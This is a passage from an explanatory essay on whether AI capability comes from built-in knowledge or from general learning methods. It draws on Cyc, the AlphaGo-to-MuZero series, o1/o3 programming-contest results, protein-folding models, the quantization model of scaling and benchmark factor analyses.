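Hanson predicted that if knowledge was as important as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would import Cyc's knowledge, since no other source came close to it. He also expected AIs to be able to use Cyc well before they could use ordinary human writing, because Cyc was more structured. One reader objected that no major independent project had imported it, and another asked whether an AI might skip such databases and go straight to Wikipedia and the open web. Language models later did roughly that. Hanson was wrong about which source would be easier to use, but the models' need for large amounts of text fits his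 belief that an AI needs to know a lot.

### Why Cyc never learned by itself

In 2011, Hanson conceded in *Debating Yudkowsky* that Cyc "still doesn't learn fast". He suggested that it might have too little content, or that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format.

The first explanation is hard to rule out, because its defenders can always say Cyc needed more knowledge, but Lenat had estimated how much would be enough. In the early 1990s he expected that with about ten million facts, Cyc would learn more easily by reading than from its staff, and he hoped to reach that point by 1994 or 1995. Lenat (1995) still had very high hopes that language understanding and machine learning would arrive within ten years. In 2015, when Cyc had 15 million assertions, he said it was 95% of the way to the necessary amount. It later passed 25 million, but Lenat and Marcus report that people still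 checked every new assertion by hand.

If each assertion made the next one easier to add, the cost per assertion should also have fallen rapidly. Liu estimates that assertions added after 2015 cost about a seventh as much as those added before 2010. He considers this drop unimpressive for a thirty-year project, and notes that many later additions may have been customers' business rules, which are easier to write down than common sense.

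The format is a more likely explanation. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, who built a large knowledge system of his own, fully agreed with Lenat that a useful AI needs lots of built-in knowledge of the world, but he did not think logic alone was enough to represent it (*Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, 2023). Liu suspects that much of what ordinary sentences convey has no good translation into logic at all. He found only four published examples of Cyc's language system translating English into its logical language, all simple. In a 2006 test of automatic translation, reviewers judged only about half of the resulting sentences correct.

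Cyc therefore needed common sense to understand ordinary text, but it also needed to read ordinary text to acquire enough common sense. Lenat expected hand-written knowledge to break this circle, but Cyc had no general way to improve its reading by practising on text. If this diagnosis is right, Cyc mainly lacked a learning method, and another ten million assertions would not have given it one.

A more radical criticism is that Lenat was wrong to think of intelligence mainly as a collection of statements. People can't easily put into words how they recognise a face or keep their balance. Lenat and Marcus doubt that even English can fully express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener. A commenter on MinibearRex's post argued that people start with a short program and learn nearly everything else. The commenter therefore thought that if existing designs were already good enough,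 slow computers would be a more likely obstacle than missing knowledge.

### Cyc and language models

In Lenat's last paper, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed combining Cyc with LLMs. They argued that LLMs learn to produce plausible answers that may be wrong, whereas Cyc can show the source of every fact behind an answer. Cyc could flag an LLM's claim if no logical argument supported it, and an LLM could flag Cyc's conclusion if nothing like it appeared in human writing. LLMs might also translate English into Cyc's language, the task that had held Cyc back.

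Their examples of LLM errors come from models available by July 2023. In one, ChatGPT wrote that Romeo kills himself, then wrote that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. These examples are weak evidence about later models, but the argument for answers that people can trace to their sources doesn't depend on these errors.

Liu points out that the proposal is also hard to reconcile with Lenat's original argument. Lenat held that a system can't learn common sense from data unless it starts with a large store of knowledge, and that understanding English requires common sense. If an LLM can reliably translate ordinary English into logic, at least one of those claims is wrong.

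Cyc's failure is therefore strong evidence against entering a general mind's knowledge by hand. Capable people worked on it for forty years and produced a useful database that never began to learn on its own. The failure is much weaker evidence that a general mind can do without such knowledge, because the systems that overtook Cyc also hold a vast amount of it, which they learned from text that people had written for one another.

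## What happened when built-in knowledge was removed

Lenat tested what happens when people keep adding knowledge to a machine. Researchers have also done the opposite, removing something people built into a successful program and measuring the effect. The longest series of such tests comes from the board game Go. Between 2016 and 2019 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published four programs that relied less and less on what people knew about the game. DeepMind (2017) explained that human knowledge can be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable.

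### Go without human games

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150, so a complete search would have to cover roughly 10³⁶⁰ sequences. The first AlphaGo, which Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, examined only a tiny part of them. It had four main components:

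1. A *policy network* suggested moves. It learned to predict experts' choices from 30 million positions in human games.
2. A *value network* estimated who would win from a given position. It learned from games that the program played against itself.
3. A faster but cruder move predictor played positions out to the end to see who won.
4. A tree search looked ahead, using the other three to decide which moves to examine and how good they were.

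The designers also calculated useful facts about each position and gave them to the networks, such as whether a move would win a ladder, a zigzag chase that can cross the whole board. With all these hand-made features, the policy network predicted 57.0% of expert moves. It predicted 55.7% with only the board and the previous moves, still above the 44.4% reached by the best earlier program. The features therefore added little accuracy, although Silver and colleagues found that small gains in accuracy made a program much stronger.

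AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games and no hand-made features. It had one network instead of separate policy and value networks, and it no longer played positions out to the end. After three days of training, it beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol 100–0.

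### Self-play with tree search

AlphaGo Zero's network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Its weights start at random values, so its first games are random too. It improves by repeating these steps:

1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows promising moves from the current position until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined.
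2. The network evaluates the new position, and the program updates the average value of every move that led there.
3. After the simulations, the program picks a move, favouring those that the search tried most often.
4. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
5. Training adjusts the weights to bring the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the actual result.

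At each step of a simulation, the search adds each move's average value so far to a bonus, which is larger for moves that the network favours and the search has rarely tried. Apart from a scaling factor, the bonus is P ÷ (1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.7 and move B a probability of 0.3. The search tries A first. If the network rates the resulting position at −0.1, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, A's total falls to −0.1 + 0.7 ÷ 2 = 0.25. B's total is still 0.3, so the search tries B next. If the network rates that position at 0.5, B's total rises to 0.5 + 0.3 ÷ 2 = 0.65, and the search will keep returning to B as long as the network rates the positions after it highly. If 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations go through B, training moves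 the network's probability for B from 0.3 towards 0.75.

The method works because the search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. The network improves by learning to imitate the search, and the improved network then makes the next search stronger. The rules are the only part of this process specific to Go.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. A person playing one game an hour without a break would need about 560 years to play that many. The program rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, and later favored some that nobody had known. But it learned ladders only late in training, while human beginners learn them among the first things. The first AlphaGo's designers had built in knowledge of ladders.

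### What the human knowledge was worth

The 100–0 result doesn't show how much the human games and features mattered, because DeepMind changed several other things at the same time. The program's Elo ratings allow some finer comparisons. A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent should win about 75% of their games.

| Program | Human games and features | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |
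| AlphaGo, 2015 version | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, 2016 version | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | No | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm and network architecture as AlphaGo Zero but also relied on human games and features. Zero was 327 Elo points stronger and won their match 89–11. Differences in training may explain some of this gap, but the human knowledge was evidently unnecessary and may have held Master back.

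Silver and colleagues also tested the network architecture separately by training four networks on the same set of games. Residual layers, a technique from image recognition that adds shortcuts between layers, raised the rating by over 600 points. Merging the policy and value networks raised it by about another 600. Together, the two changes added more than three times the rating difference between Master and Zero, so the general design changes clearly mattered more than the Go knowledge. This is close to the controlled comparison that could help settle the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, but it covers only one game.

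The search mattered even more. Without it, the finished network's Elo rating fell by 2,130 points, to slightly below that of the 2015 program. DeepMind had removed human knowledge of how to play Go but kept a search method that people had designed.

A program can depend on a part that the task itself doesn't require, as the earlier AlphaGo shows. In 2016, a version that combined the value network with playing positions out to the end won at least 95% of its games against versions that relied more heavily on one or the other. The network trained on human moves also worked better in the search than a stronger one trained further by self-play, perhaps because people consider a wider variety of moves. Testing the parts one at a time would have favored keeping both the playouts and the human games, yet AlphaGo Zero was much stronger without either.

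### More games and fewer rules

DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, applied the same method to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Its main chess opponent was Stockfish, a program with hand-written rules for judging positions that programmers had refined for years. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72. Critics objected to Stockfish's settings, but AlphaZero also won a longer match, whose results DeepMind published in 2018, with 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws.

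AlphaZero also did not use the symmetries of Go. Rotating or reflecting the board does not change the value of a Go position, and AlphaGo Zero used this fact to learn more from each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that AlphaZero was slightly stronger without it.

The search still used the rules to work out the position each imagined move would lead to. MuZero, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learned to predict the consequences instead. It turns the board or screen into an internal summary, then predicts how each possible action would change that summary and how promising the result would be. MuZero was still superhuman at all three board games, and it outperformed previous systems on a collection of Atari video games.

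| Program | Human games | Hand-made features | Go symmetries | Rules inside the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaZero | No | No | No | Yes |
| MuZero | No | No | No | No |

DeepMind removed the rules from MuZero's planning, but MuZero still needed them for practice. The software that ran its games enforced the rules, supplied the legal moves in the current position and reported the winner.

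Doing without built-in knowledge also takes a lot of computation. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate its practice games. In 2019 David Wu's Go program KataGo reduced the computation needed for such training about fiftyfold. Most of his improvements were general, but he also put back some Go-specific inputs, including ladders. In 2020 Stockfish's developers began replacing their hand-written evaluation rules with a small learned network, but they kept their specialised chess search. Stockfish has usually beaten open-source programs based on AlphaZero's method. Built-in knowledge can therefore make a program more efficient even when the program could learn everything without it.

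### One more tool or a change of method

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. DeepMind discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, and the program improved. As he understood Hanson's view, such stores of knowledge were supposed to prevent rapid gains. A single laboratory also pulled ahead without buying specialised components from many other companies. Within about two years, computer Go went from never having beaten a professional to far beyond any human, without any program needing to redesign itself. Yudkowsky admitted he would have lost money betting against such fast progress.

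Hanson replied that computer science has long had simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He considered AlphaGo Zero another such tool, and he had never claimed that researchers had found them all. Most useful software combines many simple tools in complicated ways, and managing that complexity is usually the main problem. He therefore thought that the best evidence would come from the complexity of systems with broad abilities, and that a program with one ability provided little.

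One participant objected that AlphaGo Zero had done more than add a tool, because one method had replaced most of the many parts that earlier game programs combined to capture the structure of a game. Another, who found Hanson more convincing overall, said that a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex would favour Yudkowsky. Hanson agreed that this reasonably described the most relevant evidence.

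AlphaGo Zero weakens the idea that a newcomer must inherit human knowledge, at least where practice is easy to get. But it doesn't show that a strong player needs little knowledge, because the program replaced human Go knowledge with its own. It also gives only limited support to the idea of a lasting lead, because Facebook reproduced the method in 2018 and its program beat leading professionals 20–0. Yudkowsky said Hanson's position could still hold if the wider world contains many facts that are hard to learn however fast a system thinks. Go can't test this, because its rules contain everything a player needs to know.

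Gary Marcus, who later wrote with Lenat about Cyc, disputed the claim that AlphaGo Zero had started as a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, listed what DeepMind had built in:

- the tree search
- convolutional layers, which recognise the same pattern anywhere on the board
- the method for using Go's symmetries
- the board and the rules

Marcus added that many members of the team, including Fan Hui, already knew Go well. An earlier DeepMind system that learned Atari games from the screen had far less built in, with no rules, no game-specific features and no tree search. Marcus thought it plausible that this system could not master Go without changes, and concluded that AlphaGo's strength came partly from its extra built-in structure.

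Later programs did without some of the items on his list. AlphaZero dropped the symmetries, and MuZero dropped the rules from its search. MuZero also partly supports his prediction that a system able to handle both video games and board games would probably need more built-in machinery than either earlier system. It needed the tree search that the Atari system lacked, but it could learn how the games worked.

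Marcus also warned against generalising from these games, in which players can see the whole board, chance plays no part and one side's gain is the other's loss. A method that works for such games may well work for similar ones, but he saw no particular reason to expect it to work for language or social life. He suggested ten things that an AI might need from the start, including representations of objects, places and causes. When asked about the list in a 2017 debate, the AI researcher Yann LeCun answered that none of the ten had to be innate.

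### Programming contests

For programming, OpenAI made its own comparison between human design and further training. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) covers o1 and o3, two language models that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI entered a specialised version of the first, called o1-ioi, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. Contestants had ten hours to solve six problems and could submit up to 50 programs for each. OpenAI gave o1-ioi extra training in programming and designed a strategy for choosing what to submit:

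1. Divide each problem into the subtasks that the judges score separately, and generate 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. Have the model create 256 test inputs and check that they are valid.
3. Group together the programs that give the same outputs on every test.
4. Rank the groups by a learned quality score and by how often their programs fail tests. The engineers tuned the penalties on problems from earlier years.
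5. Submit the best programs from the best groups, starting with the hardest subtasks.

OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, which had more reinforcement learning but no such strategy. For each problem, o3 generated about 1,000 programs, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to generate.

| System | Programs submitted per problem | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 at random | 156 |
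| o1-ioi | 50 chosen by the strategy | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | 362 |
| o3 | 50 | 396 |

A gold medal required about 360 points. The third row shows that o1-ioi had often written good programs but couldn't identify them. It lost about 206 points through poor selection, and the hand-designed strategy recovered only 57 of them. By contrast, o3 had learned to check its own work. It often wrote a slow but simple program that was easy to get right, then compared the results with those of its faster solution. The engineers had designed a similar test for o1-ioi, but nobody had programmed o3 to do this.

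Results on Codeforces, a website for programming contests, show the same pattern. The extra training gave o1-ioi a rating of 1807. Rejecting programs that failed the published example tests raised it to 2092, and the full strategy raised it to 2214, so the simplest rule provided most of the strategy's benefit. o3 scored 2724 without the extra training or the strategy.

The comparison doesn't isolate the strategy's effect, because o3 was also a stronger model with more training. It shows that a stronger model could do without the strategy, but not that the strategy wouldn't have helped. OpenAI also tested o3 after the contest, using a version trained on more recent data, though it reports that the model's training data ended before the contest.

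Hand-designed strategies soon returned. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that again generates many programs, groups them by behaviour, ranks the groups and submits from each in turn. The method brought gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, to gold-medal level on the 2025 problems. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) combines specialised training with a procedure that repeatedly generates and corrects solutions. General training can make a particular strategy unnecessary, but engineers can still improve the next model's results by building a new strategy around it.

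### Olympiad mathematics

In July 2024, two specialised DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into formal languages. AlphaProof, trained with a method based on AlphaZero's, searched for proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a hand-built program for geometric reasoning. Together they solved four of the six problems, but some took up to three days.

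A year later, an advanced version of DeepMind's general model Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits, without using a formal language or a geometry program. The seven-point difference is only a rough measure of progress because the scores come from different sets of problems, but what people had to prepare clearly changed.

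Gemini still had some specialised help. DeepMind had trained it on a selected collection of good solutions to mathematical problems, and its instructions included general advice on tackling olympiad questions. The company Harmonic reported that its specialised system had solved five of the six problems in 2025 with formal proofs, the same number as the two general models. A computer can check formal proofs, whereas human experts had to grade the general models' answers.

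### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. Its designers built in a great deal of knowledge about the problem:

- It compares the protein with related proteins from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein.
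- It keeps separate information about every pair of amino acids.
- It updates this information in triangles. If A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C.
- It uses a geometric module designed so that rotating the protein doesn't affect the prediction.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, asked whether a model needs any of this. Their model, developed at Apple, uses standard transformer blocks. It starts with atoms in random positions and gradually moves them into place, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. It learns about rotation from randomly rotated training examples instead of having geometry built in.

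The table gives average scores on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the correct structure.

| Test set | AlphaFold 2 | SimpleFold |
|---|---|---|
| CAMEO22, 183 proteins | 0.863 | 0.837 |
| CASP14, 70 harder proteins | 0.845 | 0.720 |
| 62 artificially designed proteins | 0.831 | 0.852 |
| 77 proteins with no known relatives | 0.430 | 0.433 |

SimpleFold comes close to AlphaFold 2 on the first set but falls well behind on the harder one. It does at least as well as AlphaFold 2 on the last two sets, where comparison with evolutionarily related proteins offers little help. This suggests that this comparison accounts for much of AlphaFold 2's remaining advantage.

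However, SimpleFold learned largely from specialised models. Its training data included only about 160,000 experimentally determined structures. For the largest version, Wang and colleagues added almost nine million predictions from AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold, another model with protein-specific parts. The training data therefore reintroduced some of the knowledge they had removed from the architecture.

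To test how much the specialised models' predictions mattered, Wang and colleagues trained a medium-sized version without them. Trained only on experimental structures, it scored 0.606 on CASP14. They then had the model predict more structures and trained a new version on the results. After two rounds, the score was 0.649, compared with 0.680 for the version that learned from the specialised models. Training on the model's own predictions therefore produced almost 60% of the improvement that came from using the specialised models' predictions. The test still depended partly on the specialised models, because the researchers took the protein sequences from collections they had filtered using those models' confidence in their predictions.

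The system around SimpleFold's transformer blocks contains knowledge about proteins. It includes a language model trained on protein sequences and reference shapes for the amino acids from rule-based chemistry software. The designers also grouped atoms by amino acid and added a training objective for the distances between nearby atoms. SimpleFold shows that a general network architecture can do much of the work of predicting protein structure, but it doesn't show that a model could reach AlphaFold 2's accuracy without help from protein science.

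DeepMind itself has removed some of AlphaFold's built-in knowledge. According to *SeedFold* (2025), AlphaFold 3 replaced the geometric module with a general-purpose transformer, though it kept information about pairs. The paper gives this change as the reason for training SeedFold on 26.5 million structures, 147 times as many as in its experimental data. Most of the structures were predictions by earlier models. In protein folding, large amounts of data have partly replaced built-in assumptions, but much of that data came from a model that had those assumptions.

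### The bitter lesson

In March 2019 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, published a short essay, "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had all followed the same pattern. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped at first and was satisfying to them. Progress then slowed, and general methods that could use more computation, most importantly search and learning, overtook these programs. He called the lesson bitter because the winning methods used so little of what the researchers knew about the subject.

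Sutton thought the contents of minds were hopelessly complex, so researchers should build methods that can discover this content instead of writing it in themselves. Like Hanson, he expects a capable mind to hold a lot, and like Yudkowsky, he expects that general methods can acquire it. He says little in his essay about how many such methods researchers still have to find.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days that human design had moved to other parts of building the system. People had designed convolutional layers so that a network could recognise an object anywhere in a picture, chosen an architecture for each kind of problem, and collected the training data. Brooks argued that a fair comparison would count all this work and the cost of the computation. He also expected hardware to improve more slowly than before.

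The later cases support Brooks's claim that human design doesn't disappear. People designed MuZero's search, chose which of o3's programs to submit and assembled SimpleFold's training data. But what they added was usually more general than what they removed. The ladder detector they removed is useful only in Go, while the residual layers they added came from image recognition. The first AlphaGo paper notes that the search method had already helped with planning and scheduling. So Brooks's objection is stronger against the idea that AI needs only one discovery than against the idea that people can stop building in knowledge of each subject.

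### Which tasks made this possible

Each of these tasks has a clear measure of success. The rules of Go determine the winner, tests can reject a faulty program, graders can mark a proof and experiments can reveal a protein's shape. In most of them, a system can also practice without its mistakes doing harm. AlphaGo Zero could lose millions of games and use up only electricity and computer time. A system learning to negotiate treaties or run a hospital can't safely make that many mistakes on the job, although developers can build training environments that imitate parts of such work.

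Protein folding is an exception because new training data is slow to produce. A computer can generate another game of Go in moments, but determining a protein's structure by experiment can take months. SimpleFold's developers therefore trained it mainly on structures predicted by specialised models. StarCraft II, a video game in which players can't see everything their opponents do and games involve thousands of actions, also required existing data. DeepMind's 2019 program reached the level of the best human players, but it started by imitating recorded human games.

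Published cases are also selected for success, because a laboratory is more likely to publish a general system that beats a specialised one than a general system that fails. Marcus suspected that DeepMind had tried its Atari system on Go without success and never reported it. He had no direct evidence, but his wider complaint that machine-learning researchers rarely publish failures is reasonable. A fairer test would list the best specialised systems at a fixed date, then count how many had been overtaken by more general ones some years later.

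In a later discussion of the Hanson and Yudkowsky debate, one participant predicted that breakthroughs relying on subject-specific tricks would fairly soon give way to more general designs. That took about two years in Go, about a year in olympiad mathematics and less than a year in OpenAI's programming comparison. For proteins, the more general SimpleFold came five years after the specialised AlphaFold 2, which still does better on the hardest proteins in the comparison. The slowest of these four cases is also the one in which new training examples are hardest to get, though so few hand-picked cases can't establish a rule.

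## What language models learn

The general models that overtook specialised systems in programming and mathematics were all first trained to predict text. Their developers used the same training method for every subject, but the resulting networks could have either one general ability that they apply everywhere or thousands of separate skills stored in the same weights. To find out which, researchers have studied the networks' internal workings and their test scores.

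### Why predicting text takes knowledge

While a model learns to predict text, developers track its *loss*, the average number of bits it would need to encode each token. Better predictions lower the loss because they allow shorter codes.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu et al., 2023) points out that people produce text in many different ways, and a model that predicts it well has to reproduce much of what they do. It needs some physics to predict the next word in a conversation between two physicists, and arithmetic to continue "2534 + 7261 =". Nobody has to list these subjects in advance, because a model that hasn't learned chemistry has a high loss on chemistry texts, and training changes its weights to reduce that loss.

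### Many small skills and one smooth curve

As developers add weights and data, the loss falls smoothly. It roughly follows a power law, which means that every tenfold increase in size cuts the loss by about the same percentage. For six of the Pythia models, a family that anyone can download, Michaud and colleagues measured a rate at which ten times as many weights reduce the loss by about 17%. Yet particular abilities often seem to appear suddenly. Their quantization model explains both observations with three assumptions:

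1. Prediction depends on many separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta. A network either has one or doesn't.
2. Networks learn the most useful ones first.
3. The frequency with which text calls for each skill follows a power law, so a few skills are needed constantly and most are needed very rarely.

Suppose every prediction needs exactly one skill and fails without it. Half of all predictions need the first skill, 1/6 need the second, 1/12 need the third, and 1 ÷ (k × (k + 1)) need skill number k. These fractions add to 1, and a network that has learned the first n skills fails on 1 ÷ (n + 1) of its predictions.

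| Skills learned | Predictions that fail | Gain from the latest skill, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 |
| 9 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 99 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.0001 |

The first few steps would be obvious on a graph. After that the curve would look smooth, even though the network still gains each skill all at once.

The example also shows why learning rare skills takes so much data. If a network needs 100 examples to learn a skill, 10,000 examples of text are enough for nine skills, because the tenth comes up only about 91 times. A million examples are enough for 99 skills. The network therefore needs a hundred times as much data to reduce its failures tenfold. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a shortage of text. Repeating the same text adds no new rare skills, so enlarging the network helps less when new text is scarce.

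Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on an artificial task of 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, a network is given 100 zeros and ones and must determine whether three particular positions contain an odd or even number of ones. The positions differ from puzzle to puzzle, and some puzzles come up far more often than others. Networks with more weights or more data solved more of the puzzles, roughly in order of frequency. The change from guessing to solving each puzzle was abrupt, but the average loss over all the puzzles fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had designed the data to suit it.

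Results on real text were less tidy. Some tokens became much easier to predict at one particular model size, but most improved at several sizes, which fits the theory only if those predictions draw on several skills. Michaud and colleagues also sorted 10,000 tokens that a small model predicted correctly into 400 groups, based on how similarly training on each token would change the model's weights. Many groups had a recognisable theme, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. On a logarithmic graph, the group sizes declined with a slope of −1.24. The theory predicted −1.08, a difference within the method's uncertainty of at least 0.2. They said their riskiest assumption was that everything a model learns comes in separate units, and allowed that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

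Some later work builds on this assumption without testing it. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), for example, uses the quantization model to explain why a network architecture that can express more kinds of computation should learn ordinary text more efficiently. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model accurately predicts how loss falls as networks grow, but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps. The alternatives it proposes still assume separate skills, but change how networks learn them.

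Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the order of learning more directly in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 combinations of them, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They then tested models from four families, with between 410 million and 13 billion weights, at regular points during training.

The models reached a fixed level of accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, even when trained on different data. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. The models learned copying first, and multistep arithmetic and complex reasoning late. In 54 of 76 cases, they learned a combined task no earlier than its parts. The agreement between models dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues defined success relative to each model's own best score.

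These results support the idea that models learn skills in a shared order, but they also suggest that skills build on one another, whereas the quantization model treats them as independent. Liu and colleagues tested the models only about once every 20 billion tokens, so they couldn't tell whether a skill appeared all at once. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites better evidence, from work that measured language models' loss separately for different groups of examples and found sudden improvements that the average loss had hidden.

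The quantization model resembles Hanson's picture of intelligence as a few very general tools and a long list of specific ones. In 2008 he also suggested that insights follow something like a power law. However, Hanson expected a large community to build and refine the tools, while in the quantization model a single training run produces all of them.

### How models do arithmetic

Arithmetic is a useful test case because it has a short general method that schoolchildren learn. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models solve problems such as 226 − 68. To find the neurons (the individual units of a network) that mattered most, they replaced the output of one part of the network with its output for a different problem and measured how much the answer changed. In the model they studied most closely, about 200 neurons in each of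 the middle and later layers, or about 1.5% of the neurons in those layers, were enough to get most answers right.

Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One becomes active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and boosts every number in that range as a possible answer. Suppose a second neuron boosts numbers ending in 8 and a third boosts numbers from 140 to 165. None of them subtracts, but 158 is the only number that all three boost, so it becomes the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such rule.

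To test whether the rules produced the answers, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy on problems where that rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. The models still got many answers right because the remaining rules still contributed. In one model whose training history was available, the bag of heuristics was already the main source of accuracy at the earliest point where the model was good at arithmetic, so it had not replaced an earlier method.

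Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something closer to a single method. They asked three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also examined, to add two numbers from 0 to 99. The models represent each number as a position along a line and on four dials, which have 2, 5, 10 and 100 marks. Together, the line and dials form a helix. To add 27 and 15 on the ten-mark dial, a model starts at 7 and turns the dial five marks, past 0 to 2. The hundred-mark dial gives 42, and the line, which tracks overall size, distinguishes 42 from 142.

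Removing the helix from the network's representation of a number did about as much damage as removing the whole representation. The helix explained other calculations less well. For whole-number division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, a general statistical summary of the same size captured more of what the model used. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that models may use additional structure for such tasks.

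The two accounts may describe the same network at different levels. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 8 could be getting its input from the ten-mark dial. If so, whether a network has one method or hundreds of rules depends partly on how detailed the description is. Hanson and Yudkowsky could disagree in a similar way about whether an improvement made of a million pieces was content or architecture. In both accounts, the machinery is useful for numbers and little else. Even within arithmetic, about 45% of the neurons that mattered for one operation did not matter for the other three.

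Neither experiment shows how a model does arithmetic when it can write out its working, because the models had to give the answer immediately. They also received numbers of up to three digits as single tokens, not as the separate digits that the school method requires. Nikankin and colleagues note that a model given one digit at a time might learn differently.

### A common factor in model scores

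Looking inside networks tends to reveal specific parts, but test scores suggest something more general. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines 41 benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates how hard each benchmark is by using models that have taken several of them, then gives higher scores to models that do well on the harder ones. One number can summarise so many tests because models that do well on one tend to do well on others. In a smaller set of benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The correlation between subjects such as mathematics and programming (0.68) was almost as high as the correlation within them (0.79).

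In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to models' benchmark scores. This technique finds the weighted sum of scores that explains the most variance between models, then repeats the process on the variance that remains. The first component explained about half of the variance, close to the share that a common factor explains in human test scores. Every main benchmark had a positive weight in this component, so a model that scored higher on it usually scored higher on everything.

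The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at multistep computer tasks but relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI called the pattern "Claudiness". The remaining components were small enough to be noise. Epoch AI had to fill in many missing scores using those of the five most similar models, which may have made the pattern look more regular than it was.

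Other researchers have found different numbers of factors. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 analysis that found a single general factor with another from that year that found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Liu and colleagues cite a later analysis of 60 models and 44 tasks that identified eight core skills. The number evidently depends on which models and tests researchers include, so it is a poor measure of how many parts a mind has.

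A strong common factor can also appear without any general ability. Newer models are usually trained with more computing power and data, and their developers try to improve all the popular skills at once. If a company's engineers worked on mathematics and law separately, and its yearly models scored 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% in both, the scores would be perfectly correlated even if nothing the models learned about mathematics helped with law. Epoch AI warns of this problem, noting that one of its benchmarks covers models released from 2019 to 2025. Models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

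The quantization model leads to a similar result. Suppose all networks learn skills in the same order, and mathematics uses the odd-numbered skills while law uses the even-numbered ones. A network with 100 skills has 50 for each subject, and one with 200 has 100 for each. The two subjects share no skills, but the total number learned determines both scores. The consistent order that Liu and colleagues found makes this more plausible, though they tested much simpler tasks. The common factor is therefore compatible with a network made of many separate parts.

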